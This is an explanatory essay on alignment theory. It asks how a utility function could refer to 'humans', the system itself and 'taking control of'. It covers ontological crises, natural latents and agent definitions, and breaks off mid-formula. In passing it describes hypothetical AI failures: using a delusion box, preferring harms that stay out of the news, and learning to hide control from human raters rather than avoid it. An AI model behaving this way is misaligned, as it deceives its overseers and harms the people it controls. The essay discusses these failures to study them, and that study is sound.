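# Specifying "humans", "self" and "taking control of" in an AI's utility function

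## What would it take for a utility function to mention humans?

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. Part of the work is specification, which means stating a goal or a limit in a form that a machine can compute. Many of the limits people most want to state are about people, such as "This system must not take control of humans." Any adult understands that sentence, but before a machine can evaluate it, a designer has to say what counts as a human, what counts as the system itself and what counts as taking control. All three have proved very hard to define.

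Discussions of the problem usually borrow their framework from decision theory, where a goal takes the form of a utility function.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent (anything that chooses between actions) seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it works with expected utility. It takes each outcome an action could have, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results:

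EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an action, the sum runs over outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, and leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and this affects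 how a designer would have to write a prohibition.

### The control rule as a penalty

The simplest way to put the rule against taking control of humans (the "control rule") into a utility function is as a penalty. Utility equals the system's task score, minus a large constant C whenever "this system takes control of humans" is true of the outcome.

Suppose the system can choose between two plans. The bold plan scores 100 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending with the system in control of people. The cautious plan scores 80 and has no such chance. If the penalty C is 10,000, the bold plan has an expected utility of 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 90, so the system picks it. If C is a million, the bold plan's expected utility falls to −900, and the system picks the cautious plan. In this example, any C above 20,000 is enough to make the system choose the cautious plan.

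In code, though, the rule would look something like this:

```
def utility(outcome):
    score = task_score(outcome)
    if takes_control(THIS_SYSTEM, HUMANS, outcome):
        score = score - C
    return score
```

The third line runs only if somebody has written a function called `takes_control` that accepts a description of an outcome and returns true or false. The names in that line are there to help the programmer, and replacing `HUMANS` with `X17` throughout would not change the program's behavior. If the function returns false for some way of controlling people that its programmer never thought of, the system gives the penalty a probability of zero in that case, so even a C of a trillion subtracts nothing.

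For some goals, a programmer can write a utility function quickly. A chess program stores the board as an array in memory, and checkmate is a property of that array. The forum essay *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* contrasts such games with a system that should fetch coffee, whose utility is 1 if its owner has coffee and 0 if not. Unlike checkmate, "having coffee" is not a property of anything the programmer has already formalized, even though the goal looks no more ambitious.

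The obvious shortcut is to teach the system English first and then just tell it. The essay's answer is that the system would then need a prior goal of turning people's sentences into the functions those people meant, and of maximizing those. That goal mentions people and their meanings, and looks harder to formalize than coffee. (Whether the answer still holds for a network that has already learned the words from text is a large question of its own.)

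### What the function could read

Any version of `takes_control` has to take something as its input, and there are three candidates.

A utility function could take sensor data as its input, such as camera images, microphone signals and incoming text. The machine already has this data in numerical form. But a function that reads only sensor data can penalize only the appearance of control. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that tries to find out what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killing in worlds where no such photograph appears. The system therefore learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. A more direct failure involves what researchers call a "delusion box", a device through which an agent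 can feed itself any observations it likes. An agent whose utility depends only on observations has a strong incentive to use one.

The utility function could also be defined over the state of the physical world, down to the positions of particles. This avoids confusing a thing with its appearance, since a person under someone's control is under that control whether or not a camera shows it. But such a function is hard to write. The coffee essay compares the task to defining "cat" as a formal property of pixels, which no one in image recognition would attempt, and anyone who could do it would not need a neural network. Similarly, Armstrong (2020) argues in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* that "human being" is very hard to define unambiguously in terms of physics, and that any definition would be open to debate. The system also never has the particle positions. As *The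 Pointers Problem* observes, even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

That leaves the agent's world model, its internal representation of how things are and how the world will respond to actions. A world model contains latent variables, which the agent infers and never observes directly. Most of what people think about is latent in this sense. They infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are mostly functions of the true values of such variables. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy.

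Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that artificial agents should work in a similar way, with a utility function computed from the model the agent has inferred. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of watching a film. The images on the screen update his model of a fictional world but not his model of the real one, so a happy ending does not convince him that anything good has happened in reality. An agent designed this way could examine a delusion box, model it correctly as a device that falsifies observations, and see no gain in using it.

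Of the three, this looks like the most promising input for the control rule, but it has a drawback that Hibbard stated himself. The agent learns its model from experience, so the model does not yet exist when the designer writes the utility function. The designer has to refer to a variable without knowing what form it will take, or whether it will be there at all. (Finding an intended quantity inside a model of unknown form is called ontology identification.) The variable may also correspond to nothing outside the model. For example, a person can sincerely care about the happiness of ghosts, but a machine that tried to help would find nothing in the world to make happier. Trees, by contrast, form a pattern that recurs all over the planet, and examining one tells an observer something about the next, so a very different mind could plausibly arrive at the same concept. It is less obvious whether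 the same is true of "human" and "taking control of".

### Symbol grounding

This difficulty is a case of the symbol grounding problem, which is older than the field of AI alignment. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, never to the things the words stand for. Harnad granted that a code-breaker might succeed by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. But he thought a purely symbolic program was like someone learning Chinese this way as a first language, with neither to draw on. The program manipulates tokens according to their shape, and any meaning they have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The standard reply was that the tokens only need to be connected to the world in the right way, but Harnad thought that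 finding the right way was almost the entire problem of cognition. He suggested starting with the senses. Learned feature detectors would distinguish horses from everything else that casts an image on the retina, and the symbol "horse" would name whatever the detectors pick out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, and that he looked to neural networks for part of the solution.

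Armstrong treats grounding as a practical matter of translation. A detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, would be useless without a brief text in both Linear A and English, even though the encyclopaedia holds far more information. Some key might also turn an equally long book of random characters into truths about the world, but that key would have to be huge, because it would have to contain all the truths itself. A short key is enough for the encyclopaedia only because its author knew the world and wrote about it.

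A learned world model may contain a great deal of knowledge about people in a form its designers cannot read. To write a rule about the system taking control of humans, they need a description of how the model represents "humans", "this system" and "taking control of". Much depends on how long that description has to be.

### Measuring the length of a description

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints it, and the number 10,000 needs only 14 bits in binary, so the string has very low complexity for its length. But if a string records 10,000 fair coin tosses, the chance that any program more than 20 bits shorter can produce it is below one in a million.

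The measure's value depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts the value by at most a constant that is the same for every object, so a figure for a single object means little on its own. No program can compute the measure for arbitrary objects, so any figure given for the complexity of the concept "human" must be an estimate or a bound.

The conditional complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it from some other object, not counting the length of that input. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes the extreme case, where the input is the object itself. A program that copies its input is then enough, and its length is the same however large the object is.

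For the control rule, the plain complexity of "humans" measures how much a designer would have to write starting from nothing. Its complexity given the system's world model measures how much the designer would still have to add once the system has learned what it can about the world. The second figure could be much smaller than the first. Even a large figure would not rule out a utility function in principle. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Fake Utility Functions* that such a function can have any number of terms, and that human values probably need a great many. He was criticizing people who expected one simple principle to be enough.

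### Defining, representing, and tying a goal to a concept

People who disagree about whether "humans" is hard to specify are often answering different questions. One is whether anyone can define the concept precisely enough to settle every case. Another is whether the system can represent it, so that something in its world model tracks the presence of humans. Even with a good representation, someone still has to tie the system's goal to it, so that the penalty applies when the system actually takes control of people.

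A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. People recognize horses without being able to define them, and Armstrong notes that two agents can translate each other's term "human being" well enough if each roughly grasps what the other means by it, even if neither has a perfect definition. An exact definition of a human being in terms of molecules is useless to a machine whose model contains no molecules. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* points out that an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it. Con artists, for example, understand very well what their victims want. A system can also pursue a goal without understanding it. DeepMind's AlphaGo seems unlikely to have had any idea what Go is, but it could reliably choose winning moves because its programmers already had an exact test for a win.

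### Systems that nobody gave a utility function

Developers train today's language models rather than writing utility functions for them. In the first stage, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Foom & Doom 2* describes how this turns observation into behaviour, so where the next letter in the text was "a", the network comes to output "a". Developers then adjust the network using human ratings, automatic tests and other sources of reward. The resulting network contains no line that calls `takes_control`. The coffee essay anticipated this situation. It argued that if no one can write down a utility function about the real world in advance, proofs about such functions matter little, and the important questions are how people train AI systems and which values the training leaves in them.

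The question still arises for a trained system. If the system pursues anything, its goals refer to something, and training now determines what. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a pessimistic version, in which machine-learning systems generally end up with goals other than the ones their developers trained for. How often that happens is open to dispute, but the control rule shows how it could. Suppose human raters mark down every transcript in which the system appears to be gaining control over someone. Their marks are sensor data, like the pictures in the ranking example. If the raters catch every case, the goal of not taking control of people and the goal of not letting raters see it fit the marks equally well. If they miss some cases, the second goal earns higher marks.

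## Why can the definitions not be written down in advance?

The forum essay *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* goes through five ways of giving a machine the goal of fetching coffee, and its author finds a fault in each.

The designer could define "having coffee" in terms of physics, for example by requiring the atoms of the owner's body to be near a mixture of atoms with the composition of coffee. A sealed tin of coffee in the next room might satisfy that definition, and so might scalding the owner with coffee. Nobody would use a definition this crude, but the author expects the trouble to come from a clever one with a loophole that its designer didn't foresee, and sees no way even to start writing one without loopholes.

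Alternatively, the machine could try things, and its owner could tell it after each attempt whether he has coffee. The author sets this aside as an answer to a different question, because nobody would have specified the resulting goal beforehand. The designer could also give the order in English, but the machine would already need the goal of doing what English sentences mean. Or the designer could teach it to handle formal systems and then give it a formal version of the goal. That is even more circular, since a formal version of "I have coffee" is what the designer was looking for.

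The fifth route is an argument that some solution must exist. A person could decide to spend a lifetime slavishly maximizing someone's coffee, so such an agent is evidently possible. But this person either tries to formalize "having coffee" and gets stuck where the designer did, or relies on the ordinary meaning of the words and so isn't following a formal utility function.

The author grants that some utility function describes any agent whose choices are coherent enough, but doubts that anyone can pick the function first and then build the agent. In the discussion under the essay, the author extends this doubt to "maximize paperclips", the stock example of a disastrous goal. Nobody knows how to specify that goal or install it in a machine either. If an AI system ever did harm everyone by pursuing paperclips, it would probably have acquired the goal some other way.

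### Counting paperclips

If we write the paperclip goal as a program, the function's output is simply the number of paperclips in the part of the universe the agent can affect, and the hard part is again the input.

If the utility function takes camera images as input, the designer has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like, which nobody does. The agent also lacks object permanence, so a pile of paperclips stops counting when the camera turns away, and looking elsewhere lowers utility as much as melting the pile down. The agent would therefore do well to keep staring at the paperclips it has instead of going off to make more. The function also assumes a fixed set of sensors. If the agent adds a second camera, or takes the first one offline for repairs, the incoming numbers no longer mean what the designer assumed.

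Giving the function a memory solves part of this. AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, keeps the entire history of its actions and percepts (its sensor inputs). It has unlimited computing power and considers roughly every program that could predict its percepts from its actions. Each program ν gets a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, so every extra bit of length halves the weight. The original AIXI maximizes a reward signal that arrives with its percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may call for a goal that users can specify. It proves that a best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough history determines the utility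 to any desired precision.

The input to the utility function is still a history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where each a is an action and each e is a percept, and a paperclip is neither. The mathematics allows the utility function to be a long program that reconstructs the world from the history and counts the paperclips in it, but someone would have to write that program.

The utility function could instead read the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. The agent then has object permanence, because the estimate can include paperclips that are out of sight. It can also change its sensors, if it learns how the new signals bear on the estimate. But the designer still has to define the function in terms of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. And if the agent later reorganizes that model, a fixed function will keep reading the same memory locations, whatever they now contain.

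### The diamond maximizer

The definition of a paperclip is vague, since a bent wire might or might not count. To avoid this vagueness, researchers use the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The exercise also allows unlimited computing power and assumes there are no similar agents to compete with. This leaves the problem of tying a goal to something in the world.

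The obvious starting point is AIXI, whose hypotheses are black-box programs. The designer knows what a program's outputs mean, because they have to match the bits from the webcam, but doesn't know what anything else in the program represents. Even if one of the programs contains a model of the Earth accurate to the atom, no general rule will find the diamonds in it. Another program might predict the webcam well by simulating a universe in which a civilization evolves and has some reason to predict the webcam's bits. To count real diamonds using that program, the utility function would have to find the civilization and decode its members' thoughts, and even this would work only if they had already worked out how many diamonds there are. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would give it a reason to build a delusion box that feeds it such pictures.

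So the designer fixes the format of the hypotheses. Suppose that the designers understand atoms but have never heard of nuclear physics, and they require every hypothesis to be a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it has bonds with. The utility function now takes a few lines:

```
def diamond(universe):
    count = 0
    for atom in universe:
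        if atom.type == 6 and bond_types(atom) == [6, 6, 6, 6]:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

We also assume that the agent knows which simulated light reaches its webcam. How an agent locates itself in its own model is a separate problem. This program has no loopholes by the designers' standards.

Then the agent starts running in our universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. Its experiments produce results that no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms explains, but its designers gave it only hypotheses about classical atoms. The simplest one that fits, though a person would find it absurd, is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam.

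The utility function counts type-6 atoms in the universe that contains the giant computer. An ordinary diamond has no utility, since the agent's model treats it as data in a simulation. The agent picks its actions for their effects on the outer universe, and it isn't obvious what it would do. It behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum physics but assigns the same utility to everything that could happen in a quantum universe. Utility that is the same whatever the agent does adds equally to the expected utility of every action, so it can't affect the choice.

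The designers would want the agent to conclude that a "carbon atom" had always been a nucleus with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Reattaching a goal to a changed model in this way is called utility rebinding. A chemist does it without noticing, but a machine needs a rule that works even for discoveries nobody has made yet.

The problem would probably come up before the agent discovered any new physics. A realistic agent would switch between levels of description as needed, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than storing the whole world atom by atom. Just finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds could break the link between its model of the world and its goal.

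An agent in doubt could ask its programmers, but its goal would then need a definition of "programmer", and a discovery about physics can make that definition fail too. If the definition describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the agent later finds only quantum fields, it can no longer identify them.

### De Blanc's corridor

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this kind of breakdown an ontological crisis and proposed a procedure for repairing it. The agent has an old ontology O₀, which its programmers understood well enough to write a utility function for, and a new ontology O₁ that describes the world better. The procedure looks for a map φ from states in O₁ to states in O₀, which can send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The agent can then value a new state by translating it into old ones and looking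 up their utility.

To find φ, de Blanc ignored the labels on the states and compared how the two models behave. He wanted either model to be able to stand in for the other. An agent should be able to take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, work out there what an action would do, translate the answer back and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. This requires a second map, φ⁻¹, running from the old ontology to the new one. (Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse.) The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The procedure therefore chooses both maps to make this sum as small as possible:

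Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same two terms with the models swapped

Tˣ is a table of the probabilities that action x leads from each state to each other state, and A is a table of what the agent sees in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

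A simple search program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It settled on different answers in different runs, and the best of ten was this map from the new squares to the old:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the old corridor maps to the same end of the new one, and the new middle square is about equally likely to be either of the old middle squares. To find the utility of new square 5, the agent reads down its column, sees that it corresponds to old square 4 with certainty, and gets 1. Every other square gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

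The result would be less obvious if the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same table would then give new square 2 a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503. The structure of the two models implies half credit for the middle square, but whoever set the goal might have wanted full credit or none.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation when the ontologies are large. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. A model of the world that included people would break all of these conditions. And the procedure starts from an ontology in which someone has already written down the utilities by hand, the step that failed in the coffee essay.

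### Values defined in someone else's model

In the corridor, one agent replaces its own model. *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, concerns a person and an AI system that is supposed to serve the person's values but has a different model. The person's values depend on latent variables in the person's model, and the AI system's model may contain nothing that matches those variables.

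Depression is a realistic example. People commonly treat it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models all of these problems in detail and has no variable for depression. It ought to treat people better than someone with the cruder model could, but the people it serves have asked it to reduce depression. Adopting their model would make its predictions worse, but their request has no defined meaning in its own model. One shortcut would be to make people believe that depression had gone away, which is not what they wanted.

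An AI system could ask people more questions, but Wentworth doubts that this would be enough. It could describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those instead of pictures of possible worlds. But people would then have to predict the results of each action, using models of the world that may not be able to represent those results. For example, a premodern philosopher would have had trouble ranking a plan that involved genetic engineering.

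The system learns even less from watching what people do. Most people would like strangers on the other side of the world to be happy, but if nothing they do affects a particular stranger, their behavior contains no evidence of how much they care. Wentworth also imagines paying to have his name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, he would never find out, but he still would not have got what he wanted.

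An obvious objection is that people cope with changes like this all the time. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to. When she loses her faith, she may keep helping them out of common decency. If an AI system could learn how people revise their values, it could presumably apply the revisions itself. A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* makes the related point that a person's model of the world is better seen as a starting point for learning than as a fixed picture.

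This answer works well when a false belief supports only a few of someone's values, but less well for a person whose ideas about honesty, family and murder all rest on keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy. Such a person might predict that they would eventually settle on a new set of values, and still not trust the result. An AI system that skipped ahead to that result would be deciding something the person wanted to think through carefully.

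### When a translation must exist

Wentworth has since studied when two models must share a variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers, whichever variables he uses, as long as they account for everything the two parts have in common.

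Alice's variable has to meet two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once she knows its value, she can learn nothing more about either part of the world from the other. The second, redundancy, is that she can work out its value from either part alone. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting both. She can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any reasonably large region, and once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of another some distance away.

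The proof is fairly intuitive. Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so it must contain any information they share. Alice's variable is shared information, because it can be read off either part, so Bob's variable must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's variable mediates but isn't redundant, Bob could use one of the two parts as his latent variable. He would make all the same predictions, and for at least one choice of part, his variable would not determine hers.

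The result tolerates some error, which matters because exact cases are rare. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match, and knowing one leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

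De Blanc used temperature as an example of a goal at risk. In the example, an agent must keep a region at a set temperature, but its model of physics then changes from classical to quantum. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. If temperature is one, the new model should still contain what the agent needs. This is progress on one of Wentworth's two original questions, whether a variable in one model corresponds to anything in another.

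The theorem helps less with finding the variable, because it guarantees that Bob's variables determine Alice's but leaves someone to work out how. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Their examples are mostly physical or statistical systems, such as gases, dice and coins, and don't show that "human" or "taking control" would meet the conditions. The guarantee also doesn't cover two agents whose predictions differ, as a person's and a much more capable AI's often would.

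### Making the hypotheses readable

Another response is to restrict the agent's hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses can be any program, which is why nobody can find diamonds in them. A designer could instead require every hypothesis to be in a form people can read, such as a causal model made of objects, categories and arrows showing what affects what. Researchers call this a transparent prior because people can inspect the explanations the agent starts with.

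One candidate language for modeling the world is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that shows how each influences the others from one moment to the next. These networks can represent any computation with limited memory, so restricting models to them rules out very little. Because they describe causes, a utility function could refer to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", a phrase with no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. The hope is that the simplest accurate model of our world in such a language would already contain a category for diamond. The category might have an arbitrary label, such as number 803,844, but the designer would know where to find the list of categories.

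The designer can't know in advance how the agent's learned model will represent an object such as a diamond. *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests defining the utility function by specifications that will match the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. A specification for diamond could describe its structure, in which each atom is made of six particles of each of three kinds and shares some particles of one kind with four similar atoms arranged around it in a tetrahedron. A program could search the model for this pattern, and search again whenever the model changed. It might be possible to find "programmers" in a similar way, as the agents that caused the AI system's code to exist, which would partly solve the problem of whom to ask.

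Several difficulties remain. A network that can represent nearly any computation can also represent a simulator running some other, unreadable program, and the best hypothesis might be of this kind. The cause of a picture of a diamond could be a diamond or a printer. A search that finds several matches needs some way to choose between them, and letting the agent pick whichever is easiest to maximize would defeat the purpose. It is also unclear how a readable language should handle a model with many levels of detail, where the same diamond appears as a gem at one level and as a lattice of atoms at another.

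The same reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* sketches a stricter version. The designer writes a loose model of the things that matter, which leaves much of their behavior unspecified, and assigns utilities within it. The agent may then use only hypotheses that come with a map from their own states to the states of the loose model. A detailed state has the utility of the state it maps to, much as in de Blanc's corridor, except that nobody has to look for the map later. But the agent can never give up the loose model, even if it is a poor way of dividing up the world. Two hypotheses could also fit every observation and still place the world in different states of the loose model. The reviewer leaves open what such an agent could be guaranteed to learn.

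### From diamonds to people

All of these proposals are easier to apply to diamond than to humans. Diamond has an exact definition, but the discovery of neutrons would make even that ambiguous. A carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than the common kind, carbon-12, but forms the same bonds, so the diamond maximizer would have to decide whether it counts. Its original goal doesn't determine the right answer, though few people would care much which one it chose.

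People already disagree strongly about similar cases involving persons. Chimpanzees have brains with much the same regions as human brains, though some are smaller, and they can plan and perhaps empathize, but they don't use language with the full structure of human speech. If an AI system replaced a category of whole persons with one defined by brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition would either include or exclude chimpanzees, and so settle a moral question that biology alone can't answer. Unlike a template for carbon, which only has to describe carbon, a search template for humans would have to settle many such questions before the system started running.

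Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a collection of separate problems, some of which hardly arise for diamonds. One is that a model can become more or less detailed, as when atoms turn out to have parts, and this affects every goal. Another is that the meaning of human behavior depends on its setting. Pointing a finger at someone is harmless in one culture and deeply insulting in another, and a more detailed model of the hand wouldn't reveal the difference. The control rule depends on such distinctions, because the same instruction can be a request from a friend or an order from a jailer.

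Even physical health depends on more than physical structure. If a machine replaced a diamond with its exact molecular mirror image, the owner would lose nothing. A dog rebuilt the same way would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. Its organs would be sound and its heartbeat normal, so a vet who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could examine it and call it healthy. To tell the two cases apart, a system needs to know what people want from a diamond and what they want for a dog. A utility function that mentioned humans would need the same kind of knowledge about people for every change a capable system might make to them.

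## How could a system pick out humans, and itself, in its own model of the world?

Suppose a system has learned an accurate model of the world, and its designers can read every variable in it. To apply the control rule, they still need one test that picks out the humans in the model and another that picks out the system itself.

### Candidate definitions of "human"

A genetic test can fairly easily tell a human cell from a chimpanzee cell, but trillions of cells in a single body would pass it, so the designers also need a way to group cells into people. If they count one person per genome, identical twins count as one person, and a chimera, whose body grew from two fertilized eggs that fused, counts as two. A molar pregnancy, in which a faulty fertilization produces a mass of abnormal placental tissue, also counts as a person. Henrietta Lacks would count as alive, because laboratories still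 grow cells from the tumor that killed her in 1951.

Looking for whole living bodies deals with these cases but raises others. People can live without limbs, or with a machine doing the work of their kidneys, so the designers have to decide how much of a body is enough. A ventilator can also keep a heart beating after the whole brain has died, even though most doctors would say the patient is dead.

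A test for mental abilities would exclude that body. It would also exclude newborns if it required language or planning, and include chimpanzees if it required much less. It would probably include emulated minds too, which are hypothetical programs that simulate a particular person's brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would.

Instead of defining humans in general, the designers could list everyone alive when the system starts. The list would omit every child born afterwards, so a system that plans for centuries could wait until everyone on it had died. If the designers add all descendants born in the natural way, they have to decide about cloning and edited embryos, and they have to rule out interference by techniques that nobody has invented yet. Even the original list needs a test that recognizes the same person years later. The test has to recognize Alice each year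 without also counting her shed skin cells or an amputated leg as her, and a test based on her genome would count her clone as her too.

The four definitions give different answers about the same cases:

| Case | Human genome | Living human body | Human mental abilities | Listed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | One person | Two people | Two people | Two people |
| Cells in a laboratory dish | Human | Not human | Not human | Depends on how the list tracks people |
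| Patient in a permanent coma | Human | Human | Not human | Human |
| Emulation of a listed person | Not human | Not human | Human | Depends on how the list tracks people |
| Child born next year | Human | Human | Not at first | Not human |

A biologist could help fill in this table but couldn't determine which column to use. If the definition leaves out emulations, the system can run a million emulated people and order them around without breaking the rule. If it includes them, anyone who owns the server they run on has power over people, and switching off a computer might count as taking control of someone. Which seems worse depends on whether you think an emulation would have experiences that matter, and the designers have to take a position on that before the system starts running.

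Counting every doubtful case as human, as a precaution, can disable the rule. Suppose the definition includes laboratory cells, and the system runs a laboratory's incubators. Every plan leaves it in control of some "humans", so `takes_control` returns true for every outcome. The penalty then applies to every plan and can't affect the choice between them, so the rule gives the system no reason to avoid taking over a country.

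### Using a model of a person as the definition

Armstrong has suggested taking the definition of "human" from the AI system itself. A capable system needs to predict people for nearly anything it does, so it will learn a good model of them even if no one asks it to. The designers could use that model as the definition, so that a human is, roughly, anything the model describes well.

This gets several hard cases right without anyone having to anticipate them. Twins make separate choices, so the model has to represent them as two people. A model of human behavior wouldn't help predict what a dish of cells does, so the dish wouldn't be classed as a person.

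The main alternative raised in discussion of the proposal was to identify people directly, with a crude rule such as a list of everyone alive at the start. Such a rule is easier to write than a crude model of people, and probably safer, but a thorough model should cope better with unforeseen cases. The two approaches may be similar, since a capable system would also need a procedure for recognizing people, and the designers could use that procedure instead of the predictive model.

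Both versions depend on the purpose for which the system learned to model or recognize people. A model that predicts conversation might fit a chatbot trained on human writing better than it fits a newborn baby. If the system replaced someone with a chatbot that talked the same way, the model might not show that anyone was missing. Very accurate models raise another problem if emulated minds count as people, because a system that predicts someone in enough detail may be running an emulation of that person, and it has complete control over the emulation.

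### Looking for agents

Some researchers hope to avoid biology by defining "agent" instead of "human". They accept that concepts specific to humans are too complicated to define, but think that "agent" may have a short mathematical definition. Such a definition would suit the control rule fairly well, since people object to control largely because it overrides their choices.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it is an agent.

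They turn this into an experiment with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

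and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenters now change q to 0.1 and give the mouse time to learn this. Going right yields only 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It should also switch if they leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. A mouse that adapts in this way passes the test.

Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenters hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly finds every decision and every goal. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenters can change how every part of the situation works. People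 don't always choose optimally, and nobody could run all of those experiments on them.

The test gives a less obvious answer for a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the machine on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way. Once training ends and the network stops changing, it generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training would have produced a different network if the change had been present then.

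This definition is far too broad to pick out humans, since mice, firms and training processes also meet it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing human agency.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the observer instead. We predict a falling stone from the laws of physics and a chess player from what the player wants. They ask which kind of explanation fits a system's behavior better. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" explanation names a goal and supposes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. If the observer thinks both kinds equally likely to begin with, then

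P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

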